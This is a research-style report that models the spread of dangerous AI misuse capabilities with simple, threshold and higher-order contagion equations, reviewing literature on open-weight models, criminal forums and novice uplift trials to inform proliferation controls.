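# Modelling the spread of dangerous AI capabilities as higher-order contagion

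## What is spreading, and what kinds of contagion there are

Contagion models describe how something spreads through a population. Epidemiologists built them for disease, and social scientists later applied them to rumours, technologies and protests. Higher-order contagion models are a newer kind, in which transmission can occur within groups of three or more people as well as between two. This report is about whether such models fit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. A dangerous capability is the practical ability of an actor, such as a person, gang or state, to cause serious harm with the help of AI. Policy writers call the spread of these capabilities proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists proliferation among three reasons why the most advanced models are hard to regulate. The other two are that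 dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall them. But someone who downloads a capable open-weight model is usually not dangerous yet. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest of these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so they expect the added risk to come mostly from well-resourced actors. Many users also lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

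Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers, from ordinary users through skilled developers and professional teams to actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. But once a professional team has stripped the safeguards from a model and published the altered version, an ordinary user can download and run it without repeating that work.

### From access to harm

Arguments about proliferation often run together four stages that can lie far apart.

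| Stage | What it means | Where evidence of it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The actor can use a model | Release dates, download counts |
| Ability | The actor could get harmful work out of it | Controlled trials with volunteers |
| Attempt | The actor tries to do harm | Incident reports, account bans |
| Success | The attempt causes serious harm | Incident reports, if victims notice and disclose |

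Here, a person has "adopted" a dangerous capability once they are able to cause serious harm with it. Counting people as soon as they have access would be too early, because most people who download a model couldn't do serious harm with it. Attempts and successes are also poor measures of ability, since a capable person may not intend to attack and defenders may stop one who does.

Ability also depends on who the actor is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares each harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder, built from money, staff, materials and expertise, and AI adds rungs to it. The same added rungs may bring a trained expert to the gate but leave a novice far below it.

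Two trials show how much the gap between access and ability can vary with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks, often to expert level or beyond. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a physical laboratory, and those with model access were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the assisted group did better at one step, growing cells. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Still, counting everyone with access as an adopter would have badly overstated ability in that laboratory.

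Data from criminal communities have a different problem, which is that they mostly record talk. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) maps discussion of AI on Dread, a dark-web forum, onto the stages of fraud. Of more than 1,000 AI-related items, 86% belonged to the early stages, where people gather tools and techniques, and 62% came from a single hacking board. Only eight concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. A count of posts can't show whether AI helps fraudsters prepare but does little for them afterwards, or whether people in the middle of a fraud don't post about their software.

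Evidence from the far end of the chain misleads in the other direction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, argues that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety. This is right if ability can build up unseen before anyone uses it.

### What an actor must hold

Ability has three ingredients. The first is access to a model, such as a copy of its weights or an account with a company that hosts it.

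Tooling is the software around the model. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, stress that it should be treated separately. Early coding chatbots produced code that users had to copy and run themselves. A suitable model becomes an agent that works through a task when software runs it in a loop, feeding it the relevant files and carrying out its commands. Much of that change comes from the tooling, which people can write, sell and copy separately from any model.

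The remaining ingredient is tacit skill, which people gain by practice or from a practitioner and cannot fully learn from written instructions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes it as a kind of practical intelligence that normally takes years to acquire. Access to a model may not replace it, because a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer does not know when to ask again. Hughes and colleagues saw something similar among cybercriminals, where AI coding help went mostly to people who were already skilled, and the unskilled found it of little use compared with ready-made scripts.

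Computing power, money and intent also matter, but it makes sense to treat them as background conditions. Someone who shares weights, a program or a technique still has it afterwards, whereas someone who hands over money or hardware gives it up, so money and hardware do not multiply from contact to contact. Intent can spread between people, but that is a separate contagion with its own large literature.

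This division is a simplification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. The first two are roughly skill, and most of the others are background conditions, but operational infrastructure overlaps with tooling. The boundaries also shift as products improve, because a tool that makes a decision its user once had to make replaces a little of the skill the user needed.

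### Simple, complex and higher-order contagion

In simple contagion, each contact with a single carrier has an independent chance of passing the thing on. A cold, for example, can spread through one handshake, and more handshakes raise the odds. If each handshake has a 10% chance of infecting someone, two have a 19% chance, because the chance of avoiding infection both times is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

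In complex contagion, several contacts together raise the chance of adoption by more than they would separately. For example, someone has little reason to join a new messaging app if one friend uses it, but staying off becomes inconvenient if five do. Many models represent this with a threshold, the number or share of contacts that must have adopted before an actor adopts. Sharma and Singh (2026) define complex contagion this way in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*. In *Social Physics*, Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) warn that simple and complex contagion may occur at the same time, and that telling them apart requires suitable data and methods.

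Models of higher-order contagion include spread through groups of three or more, where the joint state of the group matters as well as its pairs. For example, if three of four people at dinner order dessert, the fourth feels a pull that three separate chats about dessert, on three different days, would not have produced. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2018) built an early model in *Simplicial models of social contagion*, in which contagion can spread through single links and whole groups. Higher-order contagion is not sharply distinct from complex contagion, since group effects are one way in which several contacts can have more influence together than the sum of their separate influences. *Higher-order null models as a lens for social systems* (2024) distinguishes repeated exposure to individuals from interaction within a group, which are easy to confuse.

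### Why one contact may not be enough

An actor might need several contacts for quite different reasons, and "complex contagion" tends to cover all of them.

One reason repeated exposure can matter is reassurance. A criminal who hears of an unfamiliar tool has good reason to be suspicious, since it may not work or may be a police trap. A single recommendation leaves that doubt in place, but three or four independent ones may remove it, even though they all say the same thing.

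The contacts may instead supply different ingredients. One provides a model, another the tooling, and a third shows the newcomer how to use them. The newcomer doesn't need persuading, and extra copies of the same model don't help. Each ingredient may spread by simple contagion on its own. Modellers call two or more simple contagions "interacting" when having one makes it easier to acquire or pass on another.

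Capabilities can also spread by joint transfer inside a group. In a small crew working in a shared channel, for example, one member might run the model while another notices where its output is wrong, and a newcomer learns by watching them argue about it. The newcomer would learn less by meeting the same two people separately.

Two checks would help to separate these cases. The first is to give the newcomer a second contact who holds exactly what the first contact held. This helps if the obstacle was doubt, but not if an ingredient was missing. The second is to replace the group with one-to-one meetings between the same people, which hinders joint transfer but not the collecting of ingredients. Nobody seems to have run either check on AI misuse. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking value the social ties and sense of community as much as the knowledge. This suggests that contact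 between people matters, but the finding is consistent with both reassurance and joint transfer.

The kind of contagion determines where a proliferation control, a measure meant to stop or slow the spread to new actors, can work. If a download is enough, one leak starts an irreversible spread, and nearly all the effort belongs before release. If actors also need tooling and skill, a government that has lost control of the weights can still restrict whichever ingredient remains scarce. If reinforcement drives the spread, there may be a critical mass, a share of adopters below which spread dies out and above which it sustains itself, and controls would only have to keep adoption below it. But in simulations by Iacopini and colleagues, group effects could make adoption jump suddenly instead of climbing gradually, so little spread in one year might not predict little spread in the next. A repackaged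 model with tooling attached could also turn a slow spread into a fast one by putting several ingredients into one download. All of this is deduced from models, not observed in AI misuse.

### Whether anyone has fitted such a model to AI misuse

No published study seems to have fitted a higher-order contagion model to the spread of AI misuse, though several have come close using different approaches.

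The closest in form is the model of release policy in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A laboratory withholds an AI model, and each type of actor obtains an adequate substitute after a random delay. With the illustrative numbers Commey chose, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. One version separates the arrival of the weights from their effective use, which also requires computing power, data, people and working routines. Commey also notes that an actor who pursues several prerequisites in parallel is ready only when the last one arrives, which is a simple case of the ingredient problem. But the model contains no contagion, because each actor acquires a substitute independently and one gang's success does not change another's chances.

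Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain diffusion by falling cost. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and as the cost falls, more actors can afford to train a model of a given quality. This is a serious rival to contagion as an explanation, because the number of capable actors could rise steeply without any contact between them. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, also traces proliferation to changes in the technology, such as smaller models and open weights, and does not model how actors pass anything to one another.

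Risk analysts need a figure for the number of attackers, and at present they ask experts for it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break cyber risk into the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage done. They put one of their nine attack scenarios to a panel of nine specialists, who disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. A tested model of spread would be most useful for estimating the number of actors.

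Work on lawful uses of AI is not much further along. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) lists only a handful of formal models of AI diffusion, covering patents, a university, a financial company and some 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), a related simulation of firms going digital, shows that including thresholds in a model does not guarantee complex contagion. Each firm has a threshold and watches how its peers perform, but adoption did not require reinforcement in the sparse, calibrated network, presumably because a firm that watches very few peers can reach its threshold through one of them.

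Hughes and colleagues provide direct evidence on offenders but do not model contagion. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, and found early adoption of AI in bulk fraud and bot farming but little sign that it had lowered the skill barrier. They judged the earlier literature largely speculative and found only three studies that used forum data, one of them based on 160 threads.

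Fitting a higher-order model would require records of who was in contact with whom, in which groups, and when each became able to do harm. Such records are scarce even for harmless behaviour. Most datasets list only pairs of people, and according to the review *Social contagion on higher-order structures* (2021), reconstructing the groups from the pairs is difficult. The review also reports that when several contagions interact, simple and complex spread can look identical at the level of the whole population, so even a perfect yearly count of actors able to do harm might not show which kind of contagion had produced them.

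## How spread by single contacts, thresholds and groups differs

The kinds of contagion differ in how many early adopters they need to start, how fast they then grow, and how hard they are to reverse. Three families of mathematical models describe these differences precisely. In each, an "adopter" can be someone who has a dangerous capability or only one ingredient of it. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, not estimates for AI misuse.

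### Single contacts

The model of simple contagion treats everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else. Let I be the share of the population that has adopted. It changes according to

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The left side is the rate at which the share of adopters changes. On the right, βI(1 − I) is the rate of new adoptions. It includes the shares of both adopters and non-adopters because an adoption requires one to meet the other. β is the number of people one adopter would convert per month if nobody else had adopted yet. The term γI is the rate at which adopters drop out, where γ is the fraction who do so each month, perhaps because a hosting company closes their account or their skills fade. Dropouts can adopt again later.

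At the start almost nobody has adopted, so 1 − I is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. Adoption then grows only if β is larger than γ, which modellers call the invasion condition. This means the average adopter must convert more than one other person during the 1/γ months they remain an adopter. As adoption rises, adopters increasingly meet people who have already adopted, and growth stops when the share of adopters reaches 1 − γ/β.

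If γ is 0.1, a β of 0.3 leads to 67% adoption, 0.11 leads to 9%, and 0.09 leads to none. Near the tipping point, a small change in β makes only a small change in the outcome. The initial number of adopters affects how long the spread takes but not the final level of adoption, except that if there are only a handful, they may all drop out by chance.

### Thresholds

In simple contagion, each contact has an independent chance of causing transmission. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) instead models people who decide whether to act based on how many others have acted. Its main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so each person joins once a certain share of the crowd has joined.

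Suppose there are 100 people in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join.

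Both outcomes follow from the rule r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops at the first level where r = F(r).

Less contrived crowds can show the same sensitivity. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around 25%. As the thresholds became more varied around that same average, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2 percentage points. And if crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose thresholds are evenly spaced, about half of them will produce one rioter or none, purely by chance. So if one criminal forum took up a tool and a similar forum did not, that would be weak evidence that their members differ much.

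Everyone in Granovetter's basic model sees the whole crowd. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead gives each person a limited set of contacts. A person with k contacts adopts permanently once at least a fraction φ of them have adopted. Someone with a threshold of 20% and five contacts needs only one of them to adopt first, but with ten contacts the same person needs two. Watts calls people "vulnerable" if a single adopting contact can convert them, which is the case when φ is at most 1/k.

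A tiny seed can set off a very large cascade only if vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the network. On a random network this requires

Σ k(k − 1)vₖpₖ > z

where pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, vₖ is the fraction of those people who are vulnerable, z is the average number of contacts, and Σ means adding up over all values of k. Dividing both sides by z shows the likeness to the invasion condition: a link from a new adopter must lead, on average, to more than one further link out of a vulnerable person. A threshold contagion that starts small therefore begins as a simple contagion among the vulnerable, and only afterwards reaches people who need several contacts.

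In this model, extra contacts connect vulnerable people to one another, but they also make each adopter a smaller fraction of a person's contacts. Watts found that large cascades in densely connected networks are rare but reach almost everyone when they happen, and that the shocks that trigger them cannot be distinguished beforehand from the many that don't. Varied thresholds made large cascades easier to trigger, because they left some people with thresholds low enough to be vulnerable.

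Whether the threshold should be a fraction of contacts or a fixed number of them depends on what the contacts provide. With a fraction, contacts who have not adopted count against adoption. That is plausible when contacts provide reassurance, since a criminal may notice that most trusted colleagues avoid a tool. It is less plausible when they provide knowledge, because an acquaintance who knows nothing about a technique doesn't undo what someone else has taught.

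### Wide bridges

A tie in a network is "long" if it connects people who would otherwise be many steps apart. Long ties greatly speed up simple contagion, because one traveller can carry a disease between distant villages. Centola and Macy (2007) define complex contagion as spread that requires contact with two or more different sources, so ten messages from the same friend count as one source. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, they showed that long ties need not speed up this kind of spread.

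Suppose people are arranged in a ring, each linked to the two nearest on either side, and each person adopts only after two of their contacts have. Adoption travels around the ring because each new adopter has two neighbours who have just adopted. A single tie across the ring does not spread adoption, because the person at its far end has only one adopting contact.

The contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several ties between two neighbourhoods, to spread from one to the other. If people need two adopting contacts, the bridge needs three ties. Two of them convert the first person on the far side, and the third, combined with a tie to that new convert, converts a second person. The far neighbourhood can then continue by itself. If people need *a* adopting contacts, the first convert requires *a* ties, the next requires *a* − 1, and so on, which adds up to *a*(*a* + 1)/2, or six ties for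 a threshold of three.

Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced more and more local ties with random ones. With a threshold of one, this always helped the contagion spread. With a threshold of two, moderate rewiring sped up the spread, but the contagion failed once about 10% of ties were random. With a threshold of three, it failed at about 3%. The failure was abrupt, with every run reaching either at least 99% of people or fewer than 1%.

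This result arises partly because each new long tie replaced a local one. Centola and Macy note that if long ties are added to the existing ones, and non-adopters do not count against adoption, extra ties can only help. Online contact often adds ties in this way, since people can join a forum without dropping their friends. It is therefore safer to conclude that a few long ties do little for complex contagion than that they hinder it.

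*Complex Contagions* relied mainly on strict thresholds, below which nobody ever adopts, and concluded that rewiring local ties into long ones can hinder spread. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes this for cases where people sometimes adopt below their threshold. An occasional adoption after one contact lets a single long tie carry the contagion to a distant part of the network, where local ties can then spread it. Centola and Macy had also tested noisy thresholds in *Complex Contagions* and found that rewiring still hindered spread, but adopters in that version could drop out, especially where they had little local support. Dropping out matters less for things people seldom lose, such as a file, so long ties may carry some ingredients of a dangerous capability better than the strict model implies.

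Bridges can also work in only one direction. Suppose that two members of one crew both know the same member of another crew, and that everyone needs two adopting contacts. The two can convert their shared acquaintance, but the acquaintance alone can't convert either of them. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, examined many networks and many distributions of thresholds. One-way paths became more common as people needed more reinforcement, even though every tie was mutual and everyone had equal influence. Contagions that needed little reinforcement tended to spread outwards from the best-connected people, while those that needed a lot tended to spread inwards from the edges, presumably because well-connected people have more chances to collect several adopting contacts. If this applies to criminal communities, watching only their most prominent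 members could miss the early stages of a spread that depends on reinforcement.

### Groups

Threshold models count how many of a person's contacts have adopted, but do not account for whether those contacts were ever together as a group. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues, 2020) explains that a list of pairs cannot show this.

In the model by Iacopini and colleagues, a group of three exerts an extra pull on its last member, on top of the separate pair contacts, once the other two have both adopted. If people mix evenly and ρ is the share of adopters, then

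dρ/dt = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + Λρ²(1 − ρ)

The unit of time is the average period someone remains an adopter, so the dropout term is −ρ. The rescaled pair rate λ is β/γ from the simple model, which is the number of people an early adopter converts one to one before dropping out. The rescaled group rate Λ is the rate at which a three-person group with two adopters converts its third member, multiplied by the average number of three-person groups a person belongs to and divided by the dropout rate. In the group term, ρ is squared because both other members must have adopted. When Λ = 0, the equation reduces to the simple model.

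Adoption holds steady where dρ/dt is zero:

0 = −ρ + λρ(1 − ρ) + Λρ²(1 − ρ)

One solution is ρ = 0, where nobody has adopted. Dividing by ρ and collecting terms leaves a quadratic equation, Λρ² + (λ − Λ)ρ + (1 − λ) = 0, with two solutions:

ρ₊ = [Λ − λ + √((Λ − λ)² − 4Λ(1 − λ))] / 2Λ

ρ₋ = [Λ − λ − √((Λ − λ)² − 4Λ(1 − λ))] / 2Λ

The expression under the root equals (Λ + λ)² − 4Λ, so the solutions are real only if λ is at least 2√Λ − Λ. When Λ is above 1 and λ lies between 2√Λ − Λ and 1, both solutions are positive. No spread and wide spread are then both stable, which modellers call bistability. The lower solution, ρ₋, is the critical mass, and adoption that starts above it reaches the upper solution, ρ₊. If λ is above 1, pair contacts alone satisfy the invasion condition, and adoption grows however small its start. If Λ is 1 or less, groups can raise the final level but create no critical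 mass.

Take λ = 0.8 and Λ = 2.5. The solutions are 0.151 and 0.529, so a start below about 15% dies out and one above it grows to about 53%. The reason is visible in the number of new adopters for each one who drops out:

| Share who have adopted | Recruited through pairs | Recruited through groups | Total per dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 15% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
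| 53% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

When 5% of people are adopters, few groups contain two of them, and one-to-one contact alone doesn't recruit enough people to replace those who leave. At 30%, recruitment through groups adds enough to replace them. At 70%, too few people remain to recruit.

Bistability also makes the spread hard to reverse. If Λ stays at 2.5 and λ rises slowly from a low level, for example because a tool becomes easier to pass on, almost nothing happens until λ reaches 1, when adoption jumps to about 60%. If λ then falls, adoption declines gradually to about 37% and collapses only when λ drops to 0.66. Between 0.66 and 1, the same value of λ can therefore go with no adoption or with wide adoption, depending on what happened before.

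Iacopini and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on 2,000 artificial individuals and on networks built from records of face-to-face contact in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. Because the contagion was simulated even on the real contact networks, the results show that real group structure is compatible with bistability, but not that anything has spread this way. The result also does not depend on elaborate contact patterns. In *Insights from exact social contagion dynamics on networks with higher-order structures*, Kiss, Iacopini and colleagues (2023) proved that the group equation becomes exact as the population grows if everyone is in contact with everyone else. Adding groups of four can produce two different levels of lasting adoption, as well as a state with none.

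Groups are bad at starting a contagion because early on, few of them contain two members who have both adopted. If 1% of people have adopted and they are scattered at random, the chance that two given members of a group have both adopted is one in 10,000. Li, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion in simplicial complexes*, found that pair contacts drove the early spread in their simulations and that groups took over later. When they switched off pair contacts after adoption had settled, adoption fell at first, but it levelled out above zero if the group rate was high enough. In the equation, adoption can persist without pair contacts when Λ exceeds 4, because 2√Λ − Λ is then negative and bistability extends to λ = 0. At Λ = 5 with no pair contacts, the critical mass is 28%.

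These results assume that early adopters are scattered. If two members of a crew of three have adopted, they can convert the third no matter how rare adoption is elsewhere. A contagion may therefore be well established in a few crews while only a tiny share of the whole population has adopted.

Whether a critical mass exists also depends on how people react to the spread. According to *Adaptive behaviors neutralize bistable explosive transitions in higher-order contagion* (2026), if people take precautions when they see risk nearby, the range of conditions that allow bistability shrinks and can vanish. The analogy with crime is imperfect because new offenders want what is spreading. But offenders might have a similar effect if they became warier as a tool attracted police attention.

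Critical mass has no standard value outside the models. *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (Ferraz de Arruda, Aleta and Moreno, 2024) reports estimates of 25% to 40% in some studies of social conventions and as low as 0.3% for changes in English usage. It also describes empirical tests of group contagion models as scarce. A figure such as 15% therefore can't be carried over to criminals or states.

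### When adopters do not drop out

Every critical mass in the group model depends on the balance between recruitment and dropping out. But people who hold some ingredients, such as a copied set of weights, hardly ever drop out. The earlier equation may better suit skills, which can fade, and tools, which can stop working when defenders adapt, but the case without dropouts should be calculated separately.

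If the dropout term is removed, pair contacts are ignored and time is rescaled so that the group rate is 1, the group equation becomes

dρ/dt = ρ²(1 − ρ)

The right side is positive for every ρ between 0 and 1. Adoption always grows, and there is no critical mass. But when ρ is small, ρ² is tiny, so the start is extremely slow. The time needed to go from a starting share s to one half is

1/s − 2 + ln((1 − s)/s)

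where ln is the natural logarithm. From 1%, this comes to about 103 time units. The simple model without dropouts, dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ), needs only the logarithmic part, or 4.6 units. The comparison assumes that the pair rate in one model equals the group rate in the other. The last column of the table shows group spread with some pair contact added, at a tenth of the group rate.

| Starting share | Pairs only | Groups only | Groups with a few pair contacts |
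|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,005 | 47 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 103 | 24 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 52 | 18 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 10 | 7 |

Starting with a tenth as many adopters adds a couple of time units to the simple contagion but makes the group contagion take ten times as long. About half of the group contagion's 103 time units pass while adoption grows from 1% to 2%, and only the last ten or so while it grows from 10% to 50%. An observer would see almost no growth for most of the period and then rapid growth, with no change in the underlying rates. This resembles the long latent periods followed by sudden cascades that *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (2026) lists among the effects of group contact.

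In the last column, adding a little one-to-one transmission to pure group spread shortens the wait from 103 units to 24. This suggests that the results for pure group spread are fragile, and it fits the finding by Li and colleagues that pair contacts drive early spread.

Strict thresholds can stop a contagion for good even when nobody drops out. Granovetter's altered crowd stays at one rioter forever, even though that rioter never leaves. In the group equation, low adoption makes further adoption slow, whereas under a strict threshold, someone with too few adopting contacts has no chance of adopting. A gap in the distribution of thresholds, or a bridge that is too narrow, therefore stops the spread until something else changes. Real people probably seldom have such strict thresholds. If a determined newcomer sometimes succeeds after one contact, a contagion that would otherwise have stalled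 continues slowly.

### Feedback from total adoption

An actor may also respond to how widespread something is in the whole population, even without meeting more adopters. For instance, a popular program attracts more tutorials and bug fixes, so a single recommendation is more likely to lead to successful use.

Xue, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement*, modelled contagion in which the chance of transmission at each contact rises with total past adoption. Adopters in their model eventually stop passing the thing on and never start again. The feedback did not lower the appeal something needs to start spreading, because nothing is popular yet at the start. But once the feedback passed a certain strength, the final size of the spread jumped abruptly at that level of appeal instead of rising from zero.

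Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion*, allowed people to give up a behaviour and adopt it again. Strong feedback produced bistability, and adoption collapsed at a lower transmission rate than was needed to start it, as in the group model. They also found that a tightly connected core helps a contagion start locally but makes it harder for it to take off throughout the network, because activity within a small core barely changes the overall total. On this account, a capability could circulate among a few specialists for a long time without a general surge in adoption.

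The two recruitment terms in the group equation combine into (λ + Λρ)ρ(1 − ρ), which is exactly simple contagion with a pair rate that rises linearly with total adoption. When people mix evenly, reinforcement within small groups and feedback from overall popularity therefore produce the same curve of total adoption. They should differ in where adoption appears, since group influence converts people in crews that already contain adopters, while popularity makes every contact with an adopter more effective, wherever it takes place.

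## When each contact supplies a different ingredient

Group influence and popularity make it easier to adopt a single thing, but an actor may instead have to collect the three ingredients of a dangerous capability from different contacts. This is probably the most natural way to model the spread of AI misuse, and it doesn't require peer pressure or groups.

### Holding all three ingredients

Suppose weights, tooling and skill each spread by simple contagion at their own rates, and let w, t and s be the shares of actors who have each. If having one ingredient doesn't change an actor's chance of having the others, the share of capable actors is w × t × s.

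*The Network Structure of Economic Output* (Hausmann and Hidalgo, 2011) uses the same rule to explain what countries export. In its model, a country can make a product only if it has every input the product needs, such as tanners for tanned leather. If a country has each input with probability r and a product needs x inputs, the country can make the product with probability rˣ. Inputs that can replace each other count as one, just as a downloaded model and an account with a hosting company can both count as access.

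In an invented population, 90% of actors have weights, 30% have tooling and 5% have skill. If holdings are independent, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.35%, are capable. If holdings are fully nested, so that everyone with skill also has tooling and everyone with tooling also has weights, 5% are capable. If none of the skilled actors have tooling, nobody is capable. So even exact counts of each ingredient would only show that the capable share is between 0 and 5%. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding help went mostly to skilled offenders, which suggests that real holdings overlap more than they would by chance.

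Capability starts slowly in this model and then grows faster than any of its ingredients. If each of three ingredients goes from 10% to 20% of actors and holdings are independent, the capable share goes from 0.1% to 0.8%, an eightfold increase while each ingredient only doubles. But there is no critical mass as long as the ingredients don't affect one another's spread. Each ingredient grows or dies out according to its own invasion condition, and if any of them dies out, so does the capability.

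An actor gains most from the last ingredient it lacks. In the "quiescence trap" that Hausmann and Hidalgo describe, if the average product needs 30 of 50 possible inputs, a country with five inputs gains nothing from one or two more, while a country with 40 can use almost any new one. The trap is much milder with three ingredients than with the 65 to 80 inputs they estimated for world trade, but the same logic applies. In the independent example, about 25.7% of actors lack only skill, 3.2% lack only tooling and 0.15% lack only weights. Giving weights to everyone would therefore raise the capable share only from 1.35% to 1.5%, while giving skill to another 10% of actors would triple it.

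### How AI reduces the number of contacts needed

The order of this kind of contagion is the number of ingredients a newcomer must collect separately. AI can lower this number in two ways. Bundling puts several ingredients into one package, for example when someone publishes a model with tooling attached. Substitution lets one ingredient replace another, for example when a tool makes decisions that once required a skilled user.

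The table shows the effects of bundling and substitution in the invented population. Bundling here means that everyone with weights also gets tooling, and substitution means that tools replace skill for half of those who lack it.

| Change | Capable if holdings are independent | Capable if holdings are nested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 5% |
| Bundling | 4.5% | 5% |
| Substitution | 14.2% | 17.5% |
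| Both | 47.3% | 47.5% |

Substitution raises the share with skill or a replacement for it from 5% to 52.5%, which makes about 14% of the population capable (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.525). The effect is so large because a quarter of the population was missing only skill. Bundling does much less by itself, and nothing in the nested case, where the few skilled people already had everything. But each change increases the effect of the other. Giving tooling to another 10% of actors would make another 0.45% of the population capable before substitution and another 4.7% after it, because tooling is by then the scarcest ingredient.

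The figure of one half is arbitrary, and the trials of novices suggest that the true fraction varies greatly between tasks. The all-or-nothing rule is also too strict, since a little skill may be enough for an easier crime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a looser formula, in which a user's capability with AI depends in some unspecified way on the user's unaided capability, the AI's capability and the external access available. It adds that demonstrating an increase requires an explicit baseline. The baseline matters for substitution because a tool that replaces skill for half of complete beginners may do little for people who are already nearly skilled.

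If one package supplies the model and the tooling and removes the need for skill, the order falls to one and the capability spreads by simple contagion. A single long tie can then carry it to a distant community. Even when the three ingredients are separate, a newcomer can get the weights through one tie and the tooling through another a year later, as long as they still have the weights. The newcomer therefore doesn't need the wide bridges that threshold contagion requires.

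### How each ingredient is lost

People hardly ever lose copied weights. Hosted access is easier to lose because, as Zhang points out, the developer can update the safety filters, watch how people use the model and revoke access. The dropout rate for hosted access therefore depends on how well the developer detects misuse.

An exploit stops working on a machine once the flaw it targets is patched. The simple contagion model assumes that adopters drop out independently, but a widely installed patch can disable an exploit for everyone who has it at nearly the same time. Tooling that directs AI agents may last longer, since it need not depend on any particular flaw. Skill fades through disuse, one person at a time, and people who practise regularly may never lose it. These are general expectations, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly the same group of actors loses exploits, tooling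 and skill.

An actor stops being capable when it loses any one ingredient, so the loss rates add. Suppose that weights last forever, an exploit works for ten months on average and skill lasts 50 months on average. The monthly loss rates are then 0, 0.1 and 0.02, so the complete set lasts 1/0.12 months on average, or a little over eight. This is close to the exploit's ten months because the exploit is lost much faster than the other ingredients.

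But actors who lose one ingredient don't have to start again. If a patch disabled all the tooling in the independent example, the capable share would drop from 1.35% to zero, but 4.5% of actors would still have both weights and skill, and each of them could become capable with one new tool. Timing also matters when ingredients are short-lived, because an exploit that stops working before its owner learns to use it contributes nothing.

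Substitution can make a capability easier to lose as well as easier to gain. Someone who relies on a tool instead of skill loses the capability when the tool stops working, whereas a skilled attacker may be able to repair the tool. Advice from a downloaded model is an exception, because it remains available as long as the file does.

### Ingredients that help each other spread

So far, each ingredient in the model has spread without affecting the others. In practice, someone with both a tool and the skill to use it is probably better at passing the tool on, since they can show a newcomer how it works. *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young, 2019) models two simple contagions that help each other spread in this way. Its examples are mostly diseases, but the model can be applied to tooling and skill.

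Everyone is in one of four states. [IS] is the share of people who have only tooling, [SI] the share who have only skill, [II] the share who have both and [SS] the share who have neither. The first letter is for tooling and the second for skill. As in epidemiology, I means infected and S means susceptible. Someone with only tooling passes it on at rate β₁, and someone with both passes tooling on at the higher rate αβ₁. Skill spreads the same way, at rates β₂ and αβ₂. People lose tooling at rate γ₁ and skill at rate γ₂.

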